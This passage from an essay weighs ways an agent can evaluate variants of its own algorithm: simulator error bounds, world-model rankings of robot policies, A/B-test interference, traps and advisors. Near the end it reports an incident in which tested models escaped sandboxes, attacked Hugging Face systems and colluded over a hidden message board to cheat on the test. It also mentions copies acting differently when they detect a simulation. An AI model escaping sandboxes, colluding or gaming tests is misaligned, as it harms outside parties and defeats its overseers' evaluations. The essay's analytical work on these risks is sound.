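But the theorem compares the prediction with a perfect judgement, and real agents fall well short of that. A chess player who knows the rules has all the information she needs to find the best move, but she still gains from playing out a few lines in her head. An agent can likewise use a simulator to work out what its information implies. The theorem limits the evidence that simulation can supply, but it doesn't determine how much simulation might help an agent use the evidence it already has.

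### Where the premises fail

The argument is weakest for agents that work entirely inside a computer. A chess program can play a million practice games under exactly the rules of the match, although its practice opponents may differ from the one it will meet. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof in a trial run just as it would in real use. In these cases the simulator is the environment, so trusting it introduces no error. The theorem doesn't apply either, because running a candidate yields new evidence. Lee and colleagues count even training a program on a small sample of the data as execution.

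How widely this exception applies depends on where the reward comes from. If an agent's only goal is to pass a fixed set of tests, the tests are its environment. If people will later use the software, the tests stand in for those people, and an agent can learn to pass them without serving anyone better. Similarly, a better score on one set of data doesn't guarantee a better score on another. In the collection of programs that Lee and colleagues used, the program that scored better on validation data, which agents consult during development, also scored better on the final test data in only 72.2% of pairs, even though the collection excluded near-ties.

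Simulators can also draw on more than a single agent's experience. The laws of mechanics apply to arrangements of objects that nobody has tried, so a physics simulator can show a crate falling off a shelf even if no crate ever has. Similarly, Parikh and colleagues note that an analyst with a structural demand model, which makes assumptions about how customers choose, can estimate sales at order sizes the shop has never placed. If other shops have ordered 60 crates, their records also help to the extent that their customers resemble this shop's, which is Holland's assumption of unit homogeneity again.

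ForeCritic, a model that reads two machine-learning programs and gives the probability that each would score higher, shows how useful other agents' records can be. It does this without simulating the runs. Lee and colleagues trained it on 5,000 pairs of programs that agents had written and run. On 12,438 further pairs from the same 26 tasks, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models. On the 501 pairs in which it had seen neither program before, its accuracy was 71.5%. The untrained version's accuracy was also 6.4 points lower on those pairs, so most of the drop seems to come from the pairs being harder. Other agents' logs may therefore help an agent evaluate programs it has never tried, but someone still had to run the programs in those logs, and all 26 tasks appeared in the training data.

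Some useful variants stay close to the agent's current algorithm. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a bound on a learned simulator's error that is the sum of two terms. The first measures the simulator's error on data like its training data, and the second measures how far the tested policy departs from the policy that collected that data. A variant that orders 41 crates instead of 40 adds little to the second term, but one that learns in an entirely different way may add a lot.

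### How small errors build up

A simulator that is nearly right at every step can still be badly wrong about a long run. Kearns and Singh introduced the standard result on this, the simulation lemma, in 2002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains the usual proof and improves on it.

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, so the total discounted reward is at most V_max = 1/(1−γ). The simulator's rewards are off by at most e_r, and its next-state probabilities are off by at most e_p, measured as the sum of absolute differences over all possible next states. Let D be the largest difference, over all starting states, between what a policy would earn in the world and in the simulator.

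At any step, the immediate reward can contribute an error of e_r. The simulator can also send the agent to the wrong next state. Whatever probability it adds to some states it must take from others, so it misplaces at most e_p/2, and each misplaced share costs at most V_max, one step later. Even from the right next state, the rest of the run can be off by D, again one step later. Hence

D ≤ e_r + γ·e_p·V_max/2 + γ·D,

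and solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ e_r/(1−γ) + γ·e_p·V_max/(2(1−γ)).

A simulator with perfect rewards and e_p = 0.01 misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step. With γ = 0.9, the agent looks about 10 steps ahead, and the bound is 0.45 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, it looks about 100 steps ahead, and the bound is 49.5 out of a possible 100.

This is a worst case, and a pessimistic one. Lobel and Parr point out that the proof lets the simulator misplace another half percent at every step, even in runs that have already gone astray, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track instead how much of the real and simulated distributions still overlap, and obtain

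D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−e_r)/(1−γ(1−e_p/2)).

For the same simulator, this gives a maximum error of 0.43 out of 10 and 33.1 out of 100. They construct a case that reaches this bound, so no better one is possible. Suppose the real shop earns 1 every day forever, while the simulated shop goes bankrupt with probability 0.005 each day and never reopens. At γ = 0.99, the real shop is worth 100 and the simulated one 66.9. If the simulated shop could reopen with probability 0.1 on each later day, the error would shrink from 33 to about 4. Small errors in a simulator therefore matter most when they concern events that an agent can't recover from.

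The bound also covers agents that learn as they go, because an agent does the same thing in the real and simulated histories as long as the two are identical. If real and simulated histories are paired to match as far as possible, a pair that has matched so far stays identical at the next step with probability at least 0.995. The guaranteed minimum probability that a pair still matches is therefore about 61% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 1,000. Comparing ways of learning takes long runs, for which the lemma gives the weakest guarantee.

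Lobel and Parr show that an agent that adopts the policy with the best simulated result can lose up to twice the error, because the simulator may overrate the policy the agent picks and underrate the one it passes over. Lee and colleagues add that the agent loses nothing if the gap between the two best options is more than twice the error. With an error of up to 33 out of 100, only a gap of more than 66 would be safe. Real simulators may do far better than this, but the lemma does not guarantee that they will.

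### Ranking two versions

To choose between two versions, an agent needs only their order. Let b be the simulator's error for a given version. Then

simulated difference = true difference + b(variant) − b(incumbent).

If the simulator leaves out a regular customer and so takes 30 euros a day off both versions' results, the difference between them is still exact. More generally, the agent doesn't know the simulator's errors for the two versions and can treat them as random. If those errors are strongly correlated, most of the error cancels when the agent subtracts one result from the other, as the effect of shared demand did in the dispatch example.

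This is the best reply to the four premises, and it works in many practical cases. Its weakness is that two versions share errors only to the extent that they visit the same situations. The variant that orders 41 crates shares nearly all of the incumbent's error, while the variant that orders 60 shares much less. The errors therefore cancel best when the versions behave alike, which is usually when there is least to gain.

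A simulator can also be right about most things and still rank programs in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues give an example with two programs, one of which succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3. The log of each run also contains ten yes-or-no entries unrelated to success, each of which is "yes" with probability 0.1 for the better program and 0.9 for the worse one. If a model must use a single probability per program for success and all ten entries, the values that make the whole log most likely are about 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse, so the model picks the worse program every time. The same model picks the better program if it is fitted to success alone.

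Limiting a model to one probability per program is artificially restrictive. But any model small enough to run has limits, and training it to reproduce everything rewards it for getting common details right, such as the table that fills most of a robot's camera footage.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose an agent tries 100 variants in a simulator. Their true profits average 200 euros a day, with a standard deviation of 5 euros. The simulator's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 euros, and are independent of the true profits. The simulated profits then have a standard deviation of √(25 + 100), or about 11.2 euros. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the variant with the highest simulated profit appears to earn about 228 euros a day.

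Only a fifth of the variance in the simulated profits (25 out of 125) comes from true differences, so on average a fifth of the winner's lead is real. The winner will earn about 205.6 euros. The simulator's estimates were unbiased across the variants as a group, but choosing the highest one favours variants whose profits it happened to overestimate. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Longer simulations don't remove it, because the errors come from the simulator itself rather than from chance within a run.

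The agent still gains 5.6 euros over a variant picked at random. If it knew both standard deviations, it could divide every apparent lead by five to get a fair estimate of the real one, but it would still choose the same variant. Searching more variants helps less than it appears to. With 1,000 variants, the winner's apparent lead rises from 28 to 36 euros, and its real lead from 5.6 to 7.2. In a similar idealised calculation, Lee and colleagues find that a judge that picks the better of two programs 61.5% of the time needs 907 candidates to do as well as a judge that is right 79.4% of the time and has 8 candidates.

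These figures assume errors of moderate size, but some simulators have faults that a variant can exploit for an enormous score. Suppose the simulator's builders overlooked spoilage because the incumbent never had milk left over. A variant that buys 500 crates whenever the dairy offers a discount will then score very well. If one variant in 100 exploits such a fault, a search through 10 variants has about a 10% chance of including one, a search through 100 has a 63% chance, and a search through 1,000 is almost certain to include one. The exploiting variant wins whenever it is included, so more search makes the result worse. A method that builds new variants from high-scoring old ones will find the fault sooner.

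Lee and colleagues also measured how a weak judge affects a search. They took AIDE, an agent that normally runs each program it writes, and had a model judge the programs instead, so that AIDE ran only its final choice. With ForeCritic as the judge, the mean score over ten tasks was 0.599, against 0.600 with real runs, and the mean time per task fell from 3,164 to 725 seconds. With a judge that was right on only 56% of pairs, the mean score fell to 0.499. A second agent showed the same pattern. Each result comes from one run per task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

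### How well simulators rank robot policies

Robotics provides the most direct evidence, because researchers can run the same policies in a simulator and on a real robot. Many recent studies use a learned world model, a neural network that generates the next camera images from earlier ones and the robot's commands. The policy acts on the generated images as if they came from a camera. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that such a model should preserve policies' real-world ranking and risks, and that realistic-looking video is not enough. *PolaRiS* (2025), which builds its simulated scenes from scans of real ones, also aims to match how policies rank and how their performance compares in the real world.

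Most studies report the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line. Some also report Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that Spearman's correlation treats all swaps alike, although confusing two nearly equal policies does little harm. It therefore adds the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, MMRV takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages over all policies. If three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 58%, swapping the lower two gives an MMRV of 0.013, and swapping the upper two gives 0.133.

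Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo to simulate a two-armed robot. They compared eight versions of one robot policy on five tasks, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked their predictions with more than 1,600 real trials in all. The simulator ranked the versions accurately. It predicted success rates that were too low but correlated with the real ones, as one would expect if most of the error is common to all versions.

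They also tested scenes unlike the training data, which is more relevant to the argument. The team used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and soft toys to photographs of the table, then physically rebuilt the scenes. For the strongest policy, the simulator predicted how the kinds of change would rank by difficulty (MMRV 0.06, Pearson correlation 0.86), though over only a handful of conditions. It also predicted that a policy told to grab a block would touch a person's hand on the way, and the robot did the same in a trial with props. So a simulator can make useful predictions about situations new to the policy, in this case probably because Veo was trained on a very large collection of other videos.

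Each test run lasted only eight seconds, and people judged success by watching the videos. The simulator made errors when simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Every policy did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the policies hard to tell apart.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report even closer agreement in *RoboWorld*. They ran eight policies in a world model for 30 seconds at a time, starting from photographs of real trials, and had a language model score the 4,186 resulting videos. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena, a public ranking based on real robots. The scoring rule gave partial credit for progress, so a policy kept some credit if the object in its gripper vanished from the video. Scoring only success or failure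 lowered the Spearman correlation to 0.922.

Jeon and colleagues then edited the photographs to show places such as a spacecraft and a mine, and still found a correlation of 0.970 with the same ranking. This shows that the policies rank much the same in the simulated spacecraft as in ordinary rooms. Nobody has run them in a real spacecraft, so we don't know whether the ranking would hold there.

Other studies also found high correlations, often in easier tests. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877 for a world model trained on a robot's undirected play. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies over 90 matched real sessions, but its world model only had to predict the results of the sequence of actions it was given from each policy. The policies never had to respond to generated images, so errors in the images could not affect their actions.

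A simulator's predictions can also correlate highly with actual results while ranking the policies wrongly. Suppose policies A and B succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 10% on a hard one. A simulator predicts 80% for A and 90% for B on the easy task, and 10% for A and 20% for B on the hard one. It puts the two policies in the wrong order on both tasks, yet the Pearson correlation over the four results is 0.96, because the predictions separate the easy task from the hard one. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task in this way, on the reasonable grounds that four methods per task are too few for a stable correlation. However, an agent choosing a variant for one task needs the correlation for that task.

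Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, did compute correlations within tasks, and the results were much worse. They tested seven world models with five policies on 20 tasks, using a conventional simulator as the reference instead of a real robot. This let them rerun the reference from the same starting scenes, and the reruns had an average correlation of 0.942 with the original runs. The best world model reached 0.597, the next best 0.260, and the worst −0.307. Three of the five policies were versions of the same policy trained on different amounts of data, so comparing them is close to comparing an incumbent with its variants.

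I don't think the 0.597 refutes the 0.989, since the two studies used different models and asked different questions. Jeon and colleagues averaged each policy's score over many tasks and scenes, so errors on single tasks could cancel, and the correlation rose as they added trials. The two results suggest that today's world models often rank policies correctly by overall performance, but much less reliably by performance on a particular task.

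Zhang and colleagues also tested small changes that make a policy fail. They chose 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes where a policy's success rate differed sharply within the pair, then measured each pair again with fresh random seeds so that lucky selection could not explain the results. The world models understated the difference in 95.2% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. An agent that relied on these models would overestimate how robust its variants are.

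The direction of the overall error also varies between simulators. Veo's success rates were too low, but *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports a small trial, with three policies and three tasks, in which both of the world models tested made tasks too easy. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces a similar bias to ordinary world models often generating a video of success when the robot had missed its grasp. This raised the scores of weak policies most, so it distorted comparisons between policies, and a search for high scores could exploit it. Further training on the outcomes of alternative actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator.

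Checking a simulator against the real world requires the kind of real trials it was meant to replace. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) acknowledges this difficulty and reports a real-world check on only one task, with three policies. Such checks are still worthwhile because a few real trials can justify relying on many simulated ones, especially for policies similar to those in the real trials.

### A small simulator of a big world

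All these studies compared fixed policies over seconds or minutes. An agent that wants to change how it learns has to compare whole lifetimes, where the simulator's size matters in another way. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis holds that the world is far larger than any agent in it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains that such an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one as its experience changes.

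Critics have mostly objected to the ways of making this idea precise. *The World Is Bigger!* argues that explicit caps on how much information the agent can hold capture the hypothesis poorly. It proposes treating the agent as a computation inside its environment, so that the environment necessarily has more capacity than the agent. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) find that the artificial environments researchers use to test continual learning change in unnatural ways and do not really place a small agent in a big world.

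A simulator can be useful even if it is smaller than the world. It may only need to be too big for the agent to master, and a data centre can run one that size for a small agent. Kumar and colleagues want simulators that preserve this imbalance between agent and environment but are small enough for quick experiments. Such a simulator is harder to provide for an agent that already uses most of the computing power available to it.

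A simulator that is too simple can favour the wrong way of learning. Suppose one version of the milk program predicts demand from the average of all past days, and another uses only the last 10 days. Demand varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 6 crates. In a simulator where average demand never changes, the first version has a typical error of 0.35 crates after 300 days, and the second 1.9. But if real demand rises by a tenth of a crate per day, the first version lags about 15 crates behind after 300 days, while the second is typically off by about 2.

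The programmer could add a trend to the simulator, and the short memory would then perform better there too. But the best length of memory depends on how fast demand changes and how often the trend reverses. The shop's records may show both if they go back far enough. If they don't, the simulator's ranking of the two ways of learning depends on the programmer's guess about the trend.

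## Running copies in the real world

An agent can avoid the simulator's errors by running the variant in the real world alongside its current algorithm. The chain of 400 shops could do this by tossing a coin for each shop to decide which algorithm it uses. Online companies call this an A/B test. The chain couldn't tell from its records how much milk from a sixtieth crate customers would buy, but a shop that orders 60 crates can observe what its customers actually buy.

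*Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) explains that online marketplaces also run such tests to try risky ideas on part of the platform before committing to them. Many companies widen a test in stages, perhaps from 1% of users to 10%, 50% and finally everyone, so they can withdraw a bad variant before most users encounter it. They want to know the global treatment effect, which is the difference between the results if everyone had the variant and if everyone had the incumbent, but neither situation exists while both versions are running.

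### Copies that affect each other

Number the shops from 1 to n, and let z_i be 1 if shop i runs the variant and 0 if it runs the incumbent. In general, a shop's profit can depend on what every shop runs, so it is Y_i(z_1, …, z_n). Under the no-interference assumption, it depends only on the shop's own version:

Y_i(z_1, …, z_n) = Y_i(z_i).

*Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) traces this assumption to Cox in 1958 and Rubin in 1974. If it holds, running the variant in a random sample of shops shows, apart from sampling error, what would happen if every shop ran it.

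Suppose it doesn't hold because the shops share a dairy. Each day the dairy gives out 2,000 euros in discounts, first come, first served, with a maximum of 50 euros per shop. The incumbent orders in the morning. When all 400 shops run it, each gets 5 euros in discounts and earns 200 euros a day, including the discount. The variant orders the evening before, so it gets the discounts first, but it has to guess the next day's weather, and its worse guesses cost the shop 10 euros a day.

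| Shops running the variant | Daily profit, variant | Daily profit, incumbent | Average over the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 200 | 200 |
| 1% | 235 | 199.5 | 199.9 |
| 25% | 205 | 195 | 197.5 |
| 50% | 195 | 195 | 195 |
| 100% | 190 | – | 190 |

When 1% of the shops run the variant, each of those four shops gets the full 50 euros and earns 35.5 euros a day more than a shop running the incumbent. When all the shops run the variant, they share the same 2,000 euros as before, and each loses 10 euros to bad guesses. A longer test at 1% would only measure the 35.5-euro advantage more precisely.

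The 1% result applies to an independent shop whose competitors will keep the incumbent. It is misleading for the chain, and would be for a developer who updates every copy of an AI agent at once. Copies of a coding agent that share a codebase could produce the same pattern, since a variant that skips its tests finishes more tasks per day as long as the incumbent's copies repair what it breaks.

Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) found a gain of this kind in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*. They gave unemployed people in Denmark personal information about vacancies and suitable occupations, and varied the share of job seekers who received it across regions. Recipients' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5–9.5% in regions where fewer than half of job seekers received it. In IZA World of Labor's *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, the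 same researchers put the gain at more than 5%. They add that recipients did no better than the control group where over 75% received the advice, which they could detect only because they had varied the share.

Interference can also make a good change look bad. In *Price Experimentation and Interference*, Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) model a platform that tests a higher price on a random selection of its products. Some customers who would have paid the higher price if it applied everywhere buy a cheaper product from the control group instead, so the test can show a loss even though raising every price would increase profit. They fitted their model to published estimates for Airbnb in large US cities and found that every market was susceptible to this error when the platform randomises listings. The experimenter can correct the bias if exactly half the products get the new price, under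 assumptions about how the two groups affect each other.

Getting the sign of a treatment's effect wrong matters more than getting its size wrong. *Limiting Bias* cites an estimate that naive analysis exaggerates a treatment's benefit about twofold, but a platform that believed the exaggerated figure would still launch the better version. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) notes that most research had examined the bias in the estimate, with little attention to the launch decisions that follow from it.

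#### Learning from each other's data

Two copies that learn can interfere with each other even if their customers never meet, because both may train on the same records. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan and Lin, 2023) calls this error symbiosis bias and confirms it in a large live test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes such a test, in which one group's algorithm recommended more newly published content. Nobody had changed the other group's algorithm, but its users also began to consume more of this content because the algorithm was training partly on the first group's clicks.

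Li and colleagues prove that sharing data between two learning algorithms can make the worse one score higher in a test. They measure an algorithm by its regret, which is how much less it earns than the best option would have earned. Their example is a greedy multi-armed bandit algorithm, which always picks the option with the highest average so far. On its own, it may abandon the best option permanently after a few unlucky results. If it has a 20% chance of doing this, and the mistake costs 10 euros a day, its expected regret is about 2,000 euros after 1,000 days and keeps growing.

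Now suppose the greedy algorithm shares records with one that still tries every option occasionally. Those trials cost money, and the losses count only against the exploring algorithm, but both algorithms learn from the results. The greedy algorithm's expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs, while the exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing slowly, so the greedy one looks better. If the company installs it everywhere, no algorithm explores any more, and the large losses return.

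According to Li and colleagues, the test picks the wrong algorithm when the worse one explores too little, but in the cases they prove, it still picks the right one when the worse one explores too much. An agent comparing ways of learning should therefore be suspicious when the version that explores less wins.

Giving each version its own records removes the problem, but the version with 1% of the shops would then learn from four shops' sales, whereas after a full release it would learn from 400. Alternating the two versions over time, which experimenters call a switchback, again requires Holland's assumptions of temporal stability and causal transience. The first fails when demand changes with the season, and the second when a customer buys something today because the other version recommended it last week.

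Li and colleagues suggest an easier check: watching the average over both groups during a staged release. If the average falls as more users move to the apparent winner, the test result probably has the wrong sign. In the dairy example, the chain's average falls from the start, even though the variant still looks better at a 25% rollout. But at 1% the average has fallen by only 10 cents per shop, which nobody would notice among ordinary fluctuations, so the warning comes after the variant has spread.

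### Waiting for the result

A real-world test has to run long enough for a variant's delayed benefits to appear. Suppose a variant keeps so much milk in stock that customers never find the shelf empty. For the first three years, the wasted milk costs each shop 5 euros a day more than the extra stock brings in. After that, customer loyalty turns the loss into a net gain of 5 euros a day. The variant breaks even after six years and is 7,300 euros ahead per shop after ten, but any test that ends within three years will reject it. Running more copies doesn't shorten the wait, because a one-month trial in all 400 shops only shows how the variant performs in its first month.

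A simulator can cover ten years in an afternoon, but the simulation lemma's guarantee is weakest for long runs. The chain could also predict later profit from early signs, such as how many customers come back. The predictor is also a model, much like the critic in actor-critic methods.

The further ahead an agent cares about reward, the longer its tests have to last. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, in proportion to how probable it considers each one. The agent follows the best policy for that hypothesis for an effective horizon, a period that covers nearly all the reward it cares about, and then picks again. If the agent discounts the future by 1% a day, 95% of the weight falls within about 300 days. At 0.1% a day, the same share takes about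 3,000 days, so one trial lasts more than eight years, and the customers and competition will have changed by the time it ends.

For many software agents this hardly matters. A recommender system optimized for clicks gets its result within seconds and can finish a useful test in a day.

### Traps

Some trials change the world irreversibly. A trap is a state from which no later action can recover, such as a bankruptcy that closes a shop for good. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example. An agent has two actions, a and b, and doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In one world, a gives a reward of 1 each time, and b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the effects of a and b are swapped.

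Let p be the probability that the agent's first action is *a*. The agent falls into the trap at once with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is at least a half, and in that world the agent's expected loss over T steps is at least about T/2. An agent that knew which world it was in would lose nothing. No learning method can improve on this, because nothing the agent sees before its first action distinguishes the two worlds. So no learner can be guaranteed near-best results in every environment with traps. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) credits the general point to Hutter's work of 2005.

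Copies help if each one faces its own trap. If all 400 shops have the same two actions, one copy can try one of them while the others wait, and the chain loses at most one shop. This is an advantage over an agent with a single body. It disappears when one copy's mistake affects all of them, for example if a scandal in one shop drives customers away from the whole chain. A staged release limits damage that grows with the number of users, but it has the same weakness, because one copy may be enough to set off a trap.

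Restoring the agent from a backup doesn't restore the world. In the earlier notation, a trap is a state w in which V(version, w) is low for every version, so bringing back the incumbent doesn't help. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) mentions an agent that arranges for a copy on another machine to carry on after the original stops receiving rewards. It says that the agent has survived under some theories of personal identity. But the copy would be in the same world, so if the agent's shop had gone bankrupt, it would still be bankrupt.

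Kosoy explains that researchers who prove regret bounds for reinforcement learning usually either assume that there are no traps or divide time into episodes. If the environment doesn't reset between episodes, they take earlier mistakes as given and don't count the later losses those mistakes cause. Algorithms that meet this standard in sufficiently general environments enter every trap they encounter. This is harmless in practice games of chess but not, in Kosoy's examples, when the agent controls a spaceship or performs surgery.

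#### A weaker guarantee, and why it is still dangerous

One response is to adopt a weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, which requires only that an agent's prospects approach the best still possible from its current situation. Leike and colleagues prove that their agent meets a version of this standard in very general environments. But as *AIXIjs* (2017) points out, every policy counts as optimal once the agent is in a trap, since no other policy would do better there. To bound the agent's lifetime loss, Leike and colleagues have to assume that it can recover from its mistakes, an assumption they call unavoidable.

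Cohen and colleagues show that even the weaker guarantee is dangerous. Suppose an agent has this guarantee for every computable environment, and no course of action in its real environment gives near-maximal rewards forever. If the agent tried something only a limited number of times, it would be ignoring a possible world that matches all its experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent has to keep trying everything in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of those things has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1%, and that chance keeps falling towards zero with further tries. The agent avoids destruction only if it loses the ability to bring it about, which Cohen and colleagues count as being incapacitated.

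I think this counts against the guarantee more than against learning in the world. AIXI doesn't have the guarantee, and may stop exploring because it expects the risk to outweigh the benefit. Cohen and colleagues call that reasonable. But such an agent may never find out that a variant it considered too risky was the best one.

#### Asking someone who knows

Kosoy argues that an agent can't avoid traps without some prior knowledge of its environment, and proposes getting it from an advisor. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still finds credible, the advisor might take that action too. Otherwise it lets the advisor act, and watches. The method requires an advisor that never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action.

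With such an advisor, making the agent's planning horizon 10,000 times longer raises the bound on its total loss about 1,000-fold, so the bound on its loss per step shrinks. The number of decisions it hands to the advisor grows only about 10-fold. The proof covers cases with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, works in far more general environments, but its guarantee is weaker. In the long run it does at least as well as its mentor, who may be far from the best. Mentee hands decisions to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching, and the probability that it hands over a decision falls to zero over time. The mentor doesn't have to recognise danger, because some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a human mentor would probably never try them.

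Both agents rely on experience that someone else already has. An experienced shopkeeper can show a program which orders are safe, but she has no comparable experience with a new learning algorithm. A program using one may place ordinary orders for months before it does anything she would have avoided.

### An experiment is also an act

Developers often test agents in a sandbox to see what the agents do without letting it affect anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this failed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in sandboxes designed to isolate them from the internet. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI uses for its public products. They got around the controls and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

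The test runs weren't isolated from one another either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the test's tasks. The inquiry covered one week in July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

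This violated the no-interference assumption, because an agent's score could depend on what hundreds of others had discovered. It also harmed parties outside the evaluation. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved, delayed some training and began to build more isolated sandboxes. These steps may prevent another incident, but they couldn't undo the intrusion.

A live test affects the world even when nothing goes wrong. In the dairy example, the variant took discounts away from the other shops from the first day. Customers get used to fuller shelves, suppliers adjust their prices, and later tests start from the circumstances left by earlier ones. The chain's testing programme, including which variants it tries, for how long and in how many shops, is therefore an algorithm with a single trajectory. The chain can't observe what it would have earned by testing half as many variants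 or running each one for twice as long.

The chain could split into two divisions and give each a different testing programme. Comparing the divisions would be informative if they shared no customers, suppliers or data. But the decision to split would be part of a larger programme, which the chain would again have run only once.

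## Why a tested copy may fare differently from the deployed agent

Even if a simulator reproduces the milk program's customers, weather and prices without error, a copy tested inside it can get results that the deployed program won't. Other people may respond differently to an agent that is really in use, and the copy may behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation.

### When others respond to what the agent is

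In the security guard example from *Embedded Agency*, a candidate who tries one random theft learns little about how a habitual thief would fare, because the interviewer judges settled dispositions. An engineer could instead run a copy modified to steal whenever theft is profitable, and follow its whole career. This works only if the simulated interviewer reads the modified copy's code. If the engineer models the interviewer on records of how real interviewers treated the honest original, the simulation will wrongly show the thief being hired and profiting from theft.

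The milk program could have the same problem with its dairy. Suppose the incumbent refuses any price above one euro a litre. The dairy knows this and rarely asks for more, but the occasional refusals cost the shop a net 10 euros a day. A variant that accepts every price avoids that loss, so it earns 10 euros a day more than the incumbent in a simulator with a perfect record of the dairy's offers. After the shop installs the variant, the dairy notices that it never refuses and charges 5 cents a litre more. On 400 litres a day this costs 20 euros, which leaves the shop 10 euros a day worse off than with the incumbent. The simulation didn't predict this because the recorded offers, though accurate, were made to a buyer the dairy expected to refuse high prices.

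A real-world trial can mislead in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat the car the same way every day, and careful driving comes out ahead because it causes fewer accidents. But once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know they always drive carefully, other drivers start to cut them off. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. People have in fact bullied timid self-driving cars in this way.

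In the usual model of reinforcement learning, what happens next depends on the current situation and the agent's action. Bell and colleagues let it also depend directly on the agent's policy. They name the resulting problems after Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a player may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box.

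Bell and colleagues also give a version with smaller stakes. Let p be the probability that the agent's policy takes only the opaque box. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box always contains 5. Taking one box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

At p = 0.9, an agent that compares its own actions finds that taking one box earns 9 and taking both earns 14. It therefore takes both boxes more often, which lowers p. But always taking both boxes earns 5, less than the 10 from always taking one.

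More experience doesn't correct this. Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner keeps trying every action and settles on a policy, that policy only takes actions that are best given the policy itself. In Newcomb's problem, only always taking both boxes meets this condition. In some other problems, the learner never settles on a policy.

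Philosophers still disagree about whether taking both boxes is rational, since the opaque box is already full or empty when the player chooses, but they don't dispute what each policy earns. An engineer can measure those earnings by testing whole variants of an agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and running a variant is one way to do that. The test is accurate only if the simulated predictor predicts the variant. If it keeps predicting an incumbent that always takes one box, a variant that takes both earns 15 in the sandbox but 5 after deployment, when the predictor predicts the variant itself.

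Near-copies of the agent can also make a test misleading. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two robots with the same code and the same experiences each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both robots cooperate at first, an engineer who edits only one to defect will measure a gain from 3 to 5. If the edit then goes to both robots, each gets 1. While the shops in the dairy example affected each other by using up the same discounts, the twins' choices match because the same code produces both, even if the robots never communicate.

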